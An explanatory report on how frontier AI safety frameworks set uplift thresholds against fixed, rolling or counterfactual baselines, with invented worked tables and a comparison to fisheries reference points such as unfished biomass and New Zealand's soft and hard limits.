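# Fixed and moving baselines in AI uplift thresholds, compared with fisheries reference points

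## Triggers, baselines and uplift

A frontier AI safety framework sets out how an AI company will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities, and what protections it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed before the end of that year. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares twelve of them. Nearly all cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks. Most also cover AI that escapes human control or speeds up AI research.

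Many of these companies promise to act once a model helps a would-be attacker a good deal more than a baseline, or point of comparison, does. The baseline may be internet search, the software available in a particular year, the company's last model or a rival's model. Some baselines are fixed. Others improve every few months because they include AI products, and it is much less clear what a promise to act on "significant" improvement over a moving baseline commits a company to.

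Fisheries managers faced the same difficulty long before AI companies did. They commonly cut the permitted catch when a stock falls below some fraction of a reference size, often an estimate of how large the stock would be without fishing. They have argued for decades about whether to revise that estimate as ocean conditions change, and about people judging a depleted stock against the one they remember from their youth.

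### If-then commitments

A framework works through if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections, and it will hold back release, or even further development, until they are in place.

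In his worked example, the capability he calls a tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person to the point where that person would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A company whose model has this ability may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. The company must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, well enough that a terrorist would be very unlikely to get them, since anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A company that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it.

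Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models next year can sign the same commitment as people who think such models will never arrive. The first group expects protections soon, and the sceptics expect to pay for little more than some testing.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, describes two judgements in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A company first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if released without extra safeguards. If so, it then asks whether the safeguards it has added reduce the risk enough to release the model or continue training it. A company can use a baseline in either judgement.

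The commitments have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" protections, although it had not yet established whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025). Several other developers also added safeguards that year because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, second *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

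### Who has published one, and what the law adds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Williams and colleagues also counted Shanghai AI Lab. The gaps are mostly in China and Europe. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades nine companies, reported that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

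Companies also rewrite these documents often. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of the texts, lists five versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2026, from 3.0 in February to 3.4. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

These texts used to be purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes how they define their capability thresholds. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and companies can sign a Code of Practice that helps them comply. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms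 of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices match both regimes.

California lets AI companies set their own thresholds. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a bargain in which companies design and disclose their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. So a company's choice of baseline, which used to be part of a voluntary document, can now become part of one it is legally required to follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, found commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would score 54% in that assessment, about three times the median.

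### The four parts of a trigger

A trigger is a rule, set in advance, that requires a given action when a measured quantity crosses a given level. In a simplified version of a typical AI trigger, a developer must strengthen its safeguards before releasing a model that gives a novice significant help towards making a biological weapon, beyond what internet search gives. This trigger has four parts.

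- The indicator is the quantity that someone measures. Here it is the share of novices who succeed at the task when they have the model.
- The baseline is the state of affairs used for comparison: novices with internet search and no model.
- The margin is the distance from the baseline at which the trigger fires. In this rule a single word, "significant", does the job.
- The response is the action that follows, in this case stronger safeguards.

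Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 novices in 100 complete a harmless stand-in for the task using search, and 20 in 100 complete it using search and the model. Call the shares p₀ and p₁. The gain is 15 percentage points. If the company has set its margin m at 10 points, the trigger fires, because

p₁ − p₀ ≥ m.

The same rule can take the form p₁ ≥ p₀ + m. The right-hand side, 15% in this example, is the reference point, meaning the level the indicator has to reach. An absolute threshold has no baseline to compare against. For example, "Act when 15% of novices succeed with the model" has only an indicator, a level and a response.

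Karnofsky's example leans towards an absolute standard, since it depends on whether the attacker has a substantial chance of success. But his ideal experiment requires both that people with the model succeed reasonably often and that they beat a control group without it. A model could meet either condition without the other. It might raise the success rate from one in a thousand to five in a thousand, a fivefold gain that leaves almost everybody failing. Or novices might succeed half the time with the model and nearly half the time without it.

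The indicator is the hardest part for testers in practice. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, because it would involve making and releasing weapons. Karnofsky lists substitutes, from laboratory work on a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties to question-and-answer tests of biology and chemistry. The cheaper tests are easier than the real task, so they are most useful for showing that a model is still far from the tripwire. He therefore proposes a buffer, which means acting when the tests suggest that the capability is near rather than waiting until it has clearly arrived.

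Companies' thresholds tend to describe the margin with adjectives such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material". The Future of Life Institute has pressed Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. A vague margin also makes the baseline harder to examine. If nobody has said how much help counts as significant, a reader who sees that the trigger was not met cannot easily tell whether the model was weak or the baseline was strong.

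### Uplift, marginal risk and absolute risk

Uplift is the gain in a person's ability to do a task with an AI model, compared with a baseline set of tools. In the invented trial, uplift is the 15-point gain. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a baseline, and absolute risk is the total risk.

A crude formula shows how absolute risk, marginal risk and uplift relate. Expected harm in a year is the number of people who attempt an attack (N), times the chance that each succeeds (p), times the damage a success does (H). If p₁ is the chance of success with the model and p₀ the chance without it, the absolute risk is N × p₁ × H, the marginal risk is N × (p₁ − p₀) × H, and uplift is p₁ − p₀. A model can therefore give large uplift but add little risk if hardly anyone would attempt an attack, while a small uplift across many attempts can add a lot. The formula can understate the risk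 a model adds because it holds N fixed, and a helpful assistant might well lead more people to try.

Williams and colleagues explain that companies prefer the relative quantities because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and there is little evidence for estimating their probability. A comparison can still be informative when the underlying probabilities are uncertain. N and H in the formula are nearly impossible to know, but if the model leaves them unchanged, they cancel out of the ratio of the two risks. That leaves p₁/p₀, which is four in the invented trial. A developer can estimate this ratio with two groups of volunteers and a safe proxy task.

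N and H cancel from the ratio but not from the difference, so anyone who wants marginal risk in expected deaths still needs them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the difference. Modellers first estimate the risk without language models, from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and then estimate what the models add. The paper also notes that loss of control over an AI system does not fit this method, since the event has no version without AI to serve as a baseline.

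Similar reasoning applies outside the study of catastrophes. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) considers organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Often nobody knows how many errors the old process makes, because outcomes arrive late or checking costs too much, and people treat it as safe by convention. Comparing the two can be more practical than measuring the true risk of either.

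Measuring a model's risk against what is already available is arguably fair as well as convenient. A model that only repeats what any library holds has not made the world much more dangerous, so it seems odd to demand expensive protections for it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models whose weights anyone can download. It treats the added risk as minimal if such a model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

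Still, this departs from older practice. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries assess how severe and how likely a harm is, before and after protective measures, and compare the results with criteria set in advance. Williams and colleagues mention a relative rule in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But that baseline is a safety record, so the rule gets stricter as trains get safer. The baseline for an AI uplift threshold is how much existing tools help an attacker, which has been increasing.

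### The baselines in use

Companies and evaluators compare models with at least six different things.

- No AI at all. Google DeepMind's weapons threshold looks for harm beyond what one would expect in a world without generative AI.
- The tools of a named year. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021.
- The tools available now. Microsoft considers what a model adds to current tools and information, including open-weight models.
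- The developer's previous model. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier version in 2024.
- A competitor's model. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable model without comparable ones, provided that it stays more protective than the rival.
- Human experts. Testers put long questions about biological risks to a model and compare its accuracy with that of specialists.

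A company can use more than one baseline. The comparison with competitors usually affects how the company responds after a model has crossed a threshold, so the same document can use a different baseline for the threshold itself. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge a model before safeguards and a separate provision about other developers to decide which safeguards to require.

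Chen and Alaga sort the options more simply in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025). A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed the companies' policies and found that these did not consistently specify which baseline applied. Practice still seemed to fall short in November 2026, when *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reported that most evaluations did not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

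Human experts fit neither label well, since the score of a specialist working without AI models does not depend on which models are available. Internet search is harder to classify. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that tests of CBRN and cyber risk typically use it for comparison, sometimes only implicitly. In 2021 it was clearly a pre-AI baseline. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their links, so the baseline in a company's framework could move from one category to the other even if the phrase "beyond internet search" stayed the same.

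In the formula, the reference point is p₀ + m. It stays fixed if p₀ is set at its 2021 level. If p₀ is instead measured with whatever is on the market, every release that helps novices a little raises the level the next model must reach before anyone has to act. Chen and Alaga worry that each model could then look safe compared with the last while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. A defender of moving baselines can reply that protecting one model achieves little when people can download an equally capable one. It is unclear whether a threshold keeps its original meaning if its baseline rises with AI.

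## Fixed, rolling and counterfactual baselines

Whether a threshold keeps its meaning depends on what moves its baseline, and adding time to the trigger formula makes this exact. Write C(t) for the indicator, measured with the newest model at time t, B(t) for the baseline and d for the margin. The trigger fires when

C(t) − B(t) ≥ d.

A fixed baseline describes one date or state and nobody updates it, so B(t) is a constant, B. Adding B to both sides gives

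C(t) ≥ B + d,

and the right-hand side is a number that never changes. A fixed relative threshold is therefore an absolute threshold under another name. If the 5% baseline in the invented trial never moves, its reference point stays at 15%. Ratios work the same way: a rule that fires when C(t) reaches k times a fixed B is an absolute threshold at kB.

Older industries often set absolute thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). AI companies have a practical reason to prefer relative thresholds because they usually publish them before anyone has measured B. An absolute figure like 15% also makes sense for only one test. On an easier stand-in task, novices with only a search engine might exceed 15%, and comparing them with a second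 group partly corrects for this.

A rolling baseline changes over time. If the baseline is the developer's previous model, and t counts releases, then B(t) = C(t − 1) and the trigger fires when C(t) − C(t − 1) ≥ d. This rule depends only on the improvement from one release to the next, so a model of any strength can pass if the previous one was nearly as strong.

### Seven models and a margin of ten points

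Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of novices succeed without AI, and that seven successive models raise the share to 8, 12, 17, 23, 30, 38 and 47%. The margin is 10 percentage points. The table gives each model's gain over three baselines, and gains that set off the trigger are in bold. For model 2, "two releases back" means no AI, and model 1 has no baseline that far back.

| Model | Novices who succeed | Gain over no AI | Gain over previous model | Gain over two releases back |
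|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3 | 3 | – |
| 2 | 12% | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 17% | **12** | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 23% | **18** | 6 | **11** |
| 5 | 30% | **25** | 7 | **13** |
| 6 | 38% | **33** | 8 | **15** |
| 7 | 47% | **42** | 9 | **17** |

The gain over the fixed baseline reaches the 10-point threshold at model 3 and stays at or above it. The gain over the previous model never reaches 10 points, although the seven steps add up to 42. The gain over the model two releases back reaches the threshold at model 4, one model later than with the fixed baseline.

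That last result depends on how often the developer releases models. If it had released an extra model, at 20%, between models 3 and 4, the 17% model would be two places behind the 23% model. The gain would then be 6 points and the trigger would not fire, even though the 23% model itself would be the same. A baseline that lags by a fixed time, such as the best model of a year ago, does not have this weakness.

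Oceanographers face the same choice between fixed and moving baselines when they count marine heatwaves, which are spells when the sea is abnormally warm compared with a reference climate. Guibourd de Luzinais, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Impacts of Marine Heatwaves and Their Effects on Long‐Term Changes*, report that under high emissions and a fixed reference climate, most of the ocean would be in an almost permanent heatwave by 2070. With the same warming but a reference climate that moves with it, they report that heatwaves hardly become longer, stronger or more frequent this century.

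A fixed baseline suits species that cannot adapt to warmer water, and a moving one suits species that can. An AI threshold requires a similar judgement about whether the people who might be harmed can adapt. If suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders more strictly each time models improve, there is some case for a baseline that moves up with the models. That case is much weaker if people have merely got used to stronger models.

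### Differences and ratios

If a ratio test replaces the 10-point margin, the trigger fires when novices succeed at least twice as often as at baseline.

| Model | Novices who succeed | Ratio to no AI | Ratio to previous model | Ratio to two releases back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1.6 | 1.6 | – |
| 2 | 12% | **2.4** | 1.5 | **2.4** |
| 3 | 17% | **3.4** | 1.4 | **2.1** |
| 4 | 23% | **4.6** | 1.4 | 1.9 |
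| 5 | 30% | **6.0** | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 38% | **7.6** | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 47% | **9.4** | 1.2 | 1.6 |

With a fixed baseline, the trigger fires at model 2, one model earlier than before, and stays on. With the baseline two releases back, it fires at models 2 and 3 and then switches off. A developer that strictly followed this second rule would strengthen its safeguards for a model with which 12% of novices succeed, then drop that requirement for one with which 47% succeed.

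The two tests part company because they set the reference point differently. Under the difference test it is B + 10, so each point added to the baseline raises it by one point. Under the ratio test it is 2B, and each point added to the baseline raises it by two. The two reference points are equal when the baseline is 10%. Below that the ratio test is easier to trip, and above it the difference test is. Model 4 falls just past the crossing. Its baseline is 12%, so the difference test fires at 22% and the ratio test at 24%, and the model scores 23%. (For any margin d and ratio k, the crossing comes at a baseline of d/(k − 1).)

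After that the ratios keep falling even though the gains grow from 11 points to 17, because the baselines grow proportionally faster.

Ratios also have a ceiling, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Chao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios*, show that the highest possible ratio is one divided by the baseline rate. That is 20 when the baseline is 5%, 2 when it is 50% and 1.25 when it is 80%. Once half of novices succeed at baseline, no model can trigger a "more than double" rule. The difference test also has a ceiling, but a 10-point margin can still be met until the baseline passes 90%.

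Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported uplift over the control group of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

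Anthropic's analysis had put significant additional risk at an uplift of 5 times or more and acceptable risk at 2.8 times or less. With a control group at 25%, the ratio cannot exceed 4, so no model could have reached the upper threshold. The company also had an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. A model could reach it only if "raw uplift" meant the score itself rather than the gain, which cannot exceed 0.75 over the same control group.

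Whether Opus 4 fell below the lower line of 2.8 depended heavily on the control group's score. Its 63% gives a ratio below 2.8 if the controls score 25%, and above it if they score 22%. Anthropic reported the control score as 25% ± 13%, so a three-point shift is well within the margin of error. Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline specifies the conditions for comparison, but testers still have to estimate the score under those conditions. Anthropic sensibly treated the ratio of 2.53 as too close to the line to rule out the threshold.

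A different baseline would have changed the reading of the same trial. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, had an uplift of 1.53 times under the updated marking scheme. If the two control groups were similar, the Opus 4 group scored about 1.65 times as high as the Sonnet 3.7 group, which would have been well within the acceptable range if the company had applied the same thresholds to that comparison.

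*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But testers can often estimate only the ratio. In medicine, the CONSORT guidelines on reporting clinical trials recommend giving both relative and absolute measures, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains.

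Reporting uplift as both a ratio and a difference would not fix a rolling baseline, but the choice between them affects how fast risk can build up under one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. A ratio test does allow this, because if each model may come just short of doubling the previous model's success rate, the rate can go from 5% to nearly 80% in four releases. With a margin of 10 percentage points, growth is only linear, but the rate can still reach nearly 45% in four releases. Whether real thresholds loosen in this way is discussed later in the report.

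### Removing the activity from the baseline

Novices can become more dangerous for reasons unrelated to AI, as laboratory equipment gets cheaper or protocols get clearer. The Frontier Model Forum objects to a fixed historical standard partly because threats evolve over time whether or not anyone releases a model. A counterfactual baseline is meant to account for such changes. It is an estimate of what the present would be like without the regulated activity, so it changes with outside causes but not with the activity itself.

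A rough sum shows how the three kinds of baseline differ. Write the success rate with the tools now available as

n + E(t) + A(t),

where n is the starting level, E(t) is what outside causes have added since, and A(t) is what AI models already on the market have added. A fixed baseline is n. A counterfactual baseline is n + E(t). A rolling baseline of current tools is the whole sum. The sum is a simplification, because the parts can interact: cheap equipment is worth more to somebody who has a model to explain it.

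If the no-AI rate in the seven-model example rises from 5% to 8% by model 3 and 9% by model 4, the choice of baseline changes which model first exceeds the 10-point margin. Model 3, at 17%, exceeds it under the fixed baseline with a gain of 12 points, but 3 of those points would have arrived without AI. Its gain over the counterfactual baseline is 9 points, so model 4, with a gain of 14, is the first to exceed the margin under that baseline. The later date will suit someone who wants to hold AI companies responsible for their own contribution, but anyone trying to limit the total danger will prefer the fixed baseline.

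Environmental law has long used counterfactual baselines. *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) requires the assessment for a large building or infrastructure project to describe both the current state of the environment and how it would probably evolve without the project. The fisheries equivalent is dynamic B0, an estimate of how large a stock would be today if nobody had fished it.

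A counterfactual baseline is clear only if it specifies what to remove. In American regulatory analysis, the baseline is a realistic picture of the world without a particular regulation, according to the Mercatus Center's *Baselines*, and it still includes any industry the rule would govern. For an AI threshold, one could remove all modern AI, one company's models, or only the model under test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* finds it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems at all and, if so, whether a company's own systems count or only its competitors'.

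Meta's 2025 framework removed the least from its baseline, excluding only the model being assessed. In a passage quoted by Williams and colleagues, a model reached the critical threshold only if the threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". The test was counterfactual, but its baseline included every rival's model, so in practice the baseline rolled forward as rivals released new ones. If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would reach the threshold, because the scenario could still occur with the other.

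Williams and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from liability law. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma. Removing any single mine would not prevent the illness, so each owner can argue that its negligence made no difference. Some courts hold all the owners liable anyway. Removing all five mines at once gives the sensible answer that the mines caused the disease.

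American legislators have chosen something close to that broader removal. California's Senate Bill 53 excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). The frontier-AI text published by the New York State Senate contains the same exclusion, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the state's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company can therefore excuse its model by pointing to a textbook that contains the same information, but not by pointing to a rival's model. It is less clear whether a company could point to a web page that somebody wrote with a chatbot.

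A no-AI baseline is harder to estimate than to describe. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tries to estimate one for five kinds of cybercrime, including ransomware attacks on small firms. Records of past attacks are a good guide only if they come from years when few criminals used AI. As those years recede, the estimate gets harder, and a modeller in 2030 will have to infer the no-AI rate from data collected when AI use is widespread. A fixed baseline also becomes outdated, but no one has to keep re-estimating it.

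### Safeguarded models, obscure models and falling baselines

Suppose a company sells a model that would enable 38% of novices to complete the task if they could use it freely. Its safeguards reduce the actual figure to 12%, because only some users get around them. A second company now plans to release the weights of a model that enables 45% to complete the task. The measured gain depends on which figure is the baseline. It is 7 points against 38%, which is too small to set off the trigger, and 33 points against 12%.

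The baseline is supposed to represent what an attacker can do today, so 12% is the right figure. For the indicator, testers have to measure the model without safeguards, as Anthropic did in its trial, because the trigger is used to decide whether the model needs them. A company that also leaves safeguards off when measuring the baseline will understate what its release adds.

In 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic restricts who can use it. A rival developer that uses "the best available model" as its baseline has to decide which form it means. For a threshold about malicious novices, it should be Fable 5, because that is the form novices can generally get.

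Getting from 38% to 12% requires knowing how well another company's safeguards work, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can find this out. Developers keep some protections confidential, and they seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own. The figure can also change suddenly if someone publishes a reliable way past the safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves its most intensive checks for open-weight releases that exceed the capabilities of the best closed models. An open model that only matches the closed ones would not get those checks, even though its users can remove protections that a closed model's users have to get around.

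An obscure model creates the opposite problem. Suppose 30% of novices succeed with a little-known model and 5% succeed without it, but only one would-be attacker in ten has heard of it. The average attacker's chance of success is then 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5%, or 7.5%. If a famous company releases an equally capable model that every attacker hears about, the success rate with the best available tool stays at 30%, but the average attacker's chance rises by 22.5 points.

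The post-AI baseline that Chen and Alaga describe in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* corresponds to the 30%. This baseline is a fair guide to a determined attacker who searches thoroughly, but a poor guide to the novices that most biological thresholds are about. Williams and colleagues list awareness among the conditions that must hold for a company to relax its safeguards without adding to misuse, and they rate it questionable. They think switching between models is probably easy in most cases, though moving from a hosted model to one that users must run themselves may not be.

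They also think a second dangerous model probably adds something for a person who already has the first. If each model gives 30% uplift alone and the two give 40% together, the second release adds 10 percentage points, and a trial that tests each model on its own will miss that increase. To measure it, testers would have to give the control group the old model and the other group both models.

Baselines can also fall. Suppose that stricter DNA screening cuts novices' success rate without AI from 5% to 2%, and that novices using a new model then succeed 13% of the time. If the trigger is a 10-point gain, the model crosses it against the counterfactual baseline (11 points) but not against the fixed one (8 points). The falling baseline has made the rule stricter, since the fixed rule would not act until the success rate reached 15%, and society's extra caution has cost the developer money. That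 seems odd, but it also prevents the new model from undoing the safety gained through screening. Ratio tests exaggerate the effect. With a baseline of 0.1%, a model doubles the success rate by raising it to 0.2%.

A rolling baseline falls when a company withdraws a model or repairs its safeguards. Suppose the models in the seven-model example come from different companies. Model 5 is 7 points above model 4, so it stays under the threshold. If model 4's developer then takes it off the market, the best remaining alternative is model 3, and model 5's gain rises to 13 points, which exceeds the threshold even though model 5 is already on sale. A company that makes the comparison only on release day will not notice. This problem rarely arises with open models, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

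## Unfished biomass and the shifting-baseline problem in fisheries

Many fisheries managers judge a stock (a fish population managed as one unit) against a fixed baseline called unfished biomass, or B0. This is the total weight of fish the stock would have if nobody had ever fished it. Hardly anyone measured that weight before fishing began, because boats had worked the best grounds for decades or centuries before the first scientific survey. Scientists therefore have to reconstruct B0 from surviving records. People without a reconstruction tend to judge the stock against what they remember.

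### Targets, limits and the largest sustainable catch

A target reference point is a stock size that managers try to stay near. A limit reference point is a size that they try hard not to fall below. Both usually depend on how much fish a stock can yield year after year, and the simplest way to work that out is a model that the biologist Milner Schaefer developed in the 1950s:

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − FB.

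Here B is the weight of the stock, whereas in the AI formulas it is a baseline. K is the carrying capacity, the largest stock the sea can support. r is the rate at which the stock grows when it is small and food is plentiful, and F is the fishing rate, roughly the share of the stock boats remove in a year. The first term on the right is natural growth and the second is the catch. Without fishing, the stock grows until it reaches K, so in this model K and B0 are the same.

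A catch is sustainable when growth exactly replaces it, so that dB/dt is zero. The sustainable catch Y at any stock size is then

Y = rB(1 − B/K) = rB − rB²/K.

To find the largest such catch, set the slope of Y to zero. That gives r − 2rB/K = 0, so B = K/2. Putting K/2 back into the formula gives

Y = r × K/2 × 1/2 = rK/4.

The fishing rate that produces the maximum sustainable yield (MSY) is the catch divided by the stock, or r/2.

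Suppose a stock's unfished biomass, K, is 1,000 tonnes and its maximum growth rate, r, is 0.4 a year. The largest sustainable catch is 100 tonnes a year, from a stock of 500 tonnes. Growth peaks at that size because a smaller stock has fewer breeding fish, while fish in a larger one compete more for food.

The same stock can also settle at a much lower size. At 180 tonnes it grows by 0.4 × 180 × 0.82, or about 59 tonnes a year, so boats that keep fishing at a rate of 0.33 will hold it there and land 59 tonnes every year. They could land the same amount from a stock of 820 tonnes by fishing at a rate of only 0.07. Steady catches from a steady stock therefore do not show that the stock is healthy, and somebody who arrived after the decline would see nothing wrong.

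In real stocks, sustainable yield often peaks below half of the unfished size (B0). The New Zealand Ministry of Fisheries' *Harvest Strategy Standard for New Zealand Fisheries* (2008) notes that several managers in the United States and Australia assume a peak at about 40% of B0 by default. The figure tends to be lower for productive species. The ministry sets no percentage for its own targets but finds targets below 30–40% of B0 increasingly hard to justify.

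### New Zealand's soft and hard limits

Scientists call the ratio B/B0 depletion, a confusing name because a low figure means a badly depleted stock. New Zealand's rule sets consequences for two levels of B/B0. In the table, BMSY is the stock size that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

| Reference point | Default level | What managers do | When they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | BMSY or better | Keep the stock fluctuating around it | – |
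| Soft limit | 20% of B0 or half of BMSY, whichever is higher | Adopt a formal rebuilding plan with a deadline | At least a 70% probability that the stock has reached its target |
| Hard limit | 10% of B0 or a quarter of BMSY, whichever is higher | Consider closing the fishery | At least a 70% probability that the stock is back at the soft limit |

This rule has the same four parts as an AI trigger, but its margin is a number rather than an adjective such as "significant".

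The ministry tells managers to treat a limit as breached once the stock is more likely than not to be below it, but to end a rebuilding plan only when they are 70% confident that the stock has recovered. The higher threshold keeps them from ending the plan too early. It also allows for the fact that a depleted stock has usually lost its older fish, which take longer to replace than the total weight does. Scientists calculate how many years the stock would need to reach its target with no fishing, and the plan may take up to twice that long.

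The soft limit also acts as a buffer, because managers have to strengthen their measures well before they would consider closing the fishery. In simulations, they look for a fishing strategy with at most a 10% chance of breaching the soft limit and at most a 2% chance of breaching the hard limit. Karnofsky's buffer for AI companies follows similar reasoning.

The ministry calls a stock "depleted" below the soft limit and "collapsed" below the hard limit. It avoids the usual word, "overfished", because poor conditions in the sea can also shrink a stock, and scientists usually cannot separate their effects from those of fishing. The required response is much the same whatever the cause. A fixed baseline in an AI threshold likewise makes no allowance for outside causes.

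These levels are defaults. Officials can depart from them if they justify it, and a breach of the hard limit obliges them only to consider closure. In submissions on the New Zealand Ministry of Fisheries' *Harvest Strategy Standard*, environmental groups generally called a hard limit of 10% of B0 too low and asked for 20% or higher. The ministry had proposed only a rebuilding plan at 20%. Even so, Fisheries New Zealand's *Review of sustainability measures April 2025* (2025) explains that the minister must consider the standard when setting rules for a stock.

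A rule can fail when it depends on a quantity that nobody can measure. In 2008, New Zealand's High Court held that officials could use the main provision for setting catches only if they had estimates of both the current stock and the stock that would give the maximum sustainable yield. That ruled out the other methods they had used since 1986. Parliament then amended the law so that, where reliable estimates do not exist, the minister can set a catch that is "not inconsistent with" the same objective.

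The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages fisheries off the US West Coast, uses a slope where New Zealand uses steps. For a stock with a full assessment, scientists first multiply the estimated weight of catchable fish by the fishing rate that should give the maximum sustainable yield, according to the council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026). The result is the overfishing limit, and the council sets the acceptable catch below it.

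A smaller stock then brings a further cut. As the New Zealand Ministry of Fisheries describes the council's "40:10" default, boats fish at a constant rate while the stock is above 40% of B0 and stop altogether below 10%. In between, the rate falls in a straight line. If D is depletion in per cent, boats may fish at

(D − 10)/30

of the full rate. At 25% of B0 that is half the full rate, and since the stock is smaller too, the catch is less than a third of what it would be at 40%.

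A sloped rule reduces the harm from errors near a threshold. If a new assessment moves a stock from 21% to 19% of B0, a New Zealand manager needs a formal rebuilding plan. Under the 40:10 rule, the same change lowers the fishing rate from 37% to 30% of the full rate.

### Estimating a stock that nobody saw

Both rules depend on B0, which the New Zealand Ministry of Fisheries defines in more than one way in its glossary. B0 can be the stock's average size in the years before fishing started, which is a fixed baseline. More generally, it is the average size the stock would have had in recent years if nobody had ever fished it. This second meaning is close to dynamic B0, which changes with conditions in the sea.

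Scientists estimate either quantity with a model of the stock. They feed in the catch history, survey results and often the ages of sampled fish, then look for the unfished size and growth rate that best reproduce the data. The trouble is that very different stocks can produce similar data. Take the stock that stays at 180 tonnes while boats land 59 tonnes a year. Growth must equal the catch, so in Schaefer's model

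r(1 − 180/K) = 59/180 ≈ 0.33,

and many pairs of r and K satisfy this equation. Here are three of them.

| Unfished size K | Growth rate r | Depletion (180/K) | Maximum sustainable yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tonnes | 0.47 | 30% | 70 tonnes |
| 1,000 tonnes | 0.40 | 18% | 100 tonnes |
| 2,000 tonnes | 0.36 | 9% | 180 tonnes |

A modest difference in the growth rate, which is hard to measure in the sea, determines whether New Zealand would leave a stock without a rebuilding plan or call it collapsed. Old catch records help scientists choose between the rows, since boats must have taken far more fish to bring a stock down from 2,000 tonnes than from 600, though the oldest records are often the worst.

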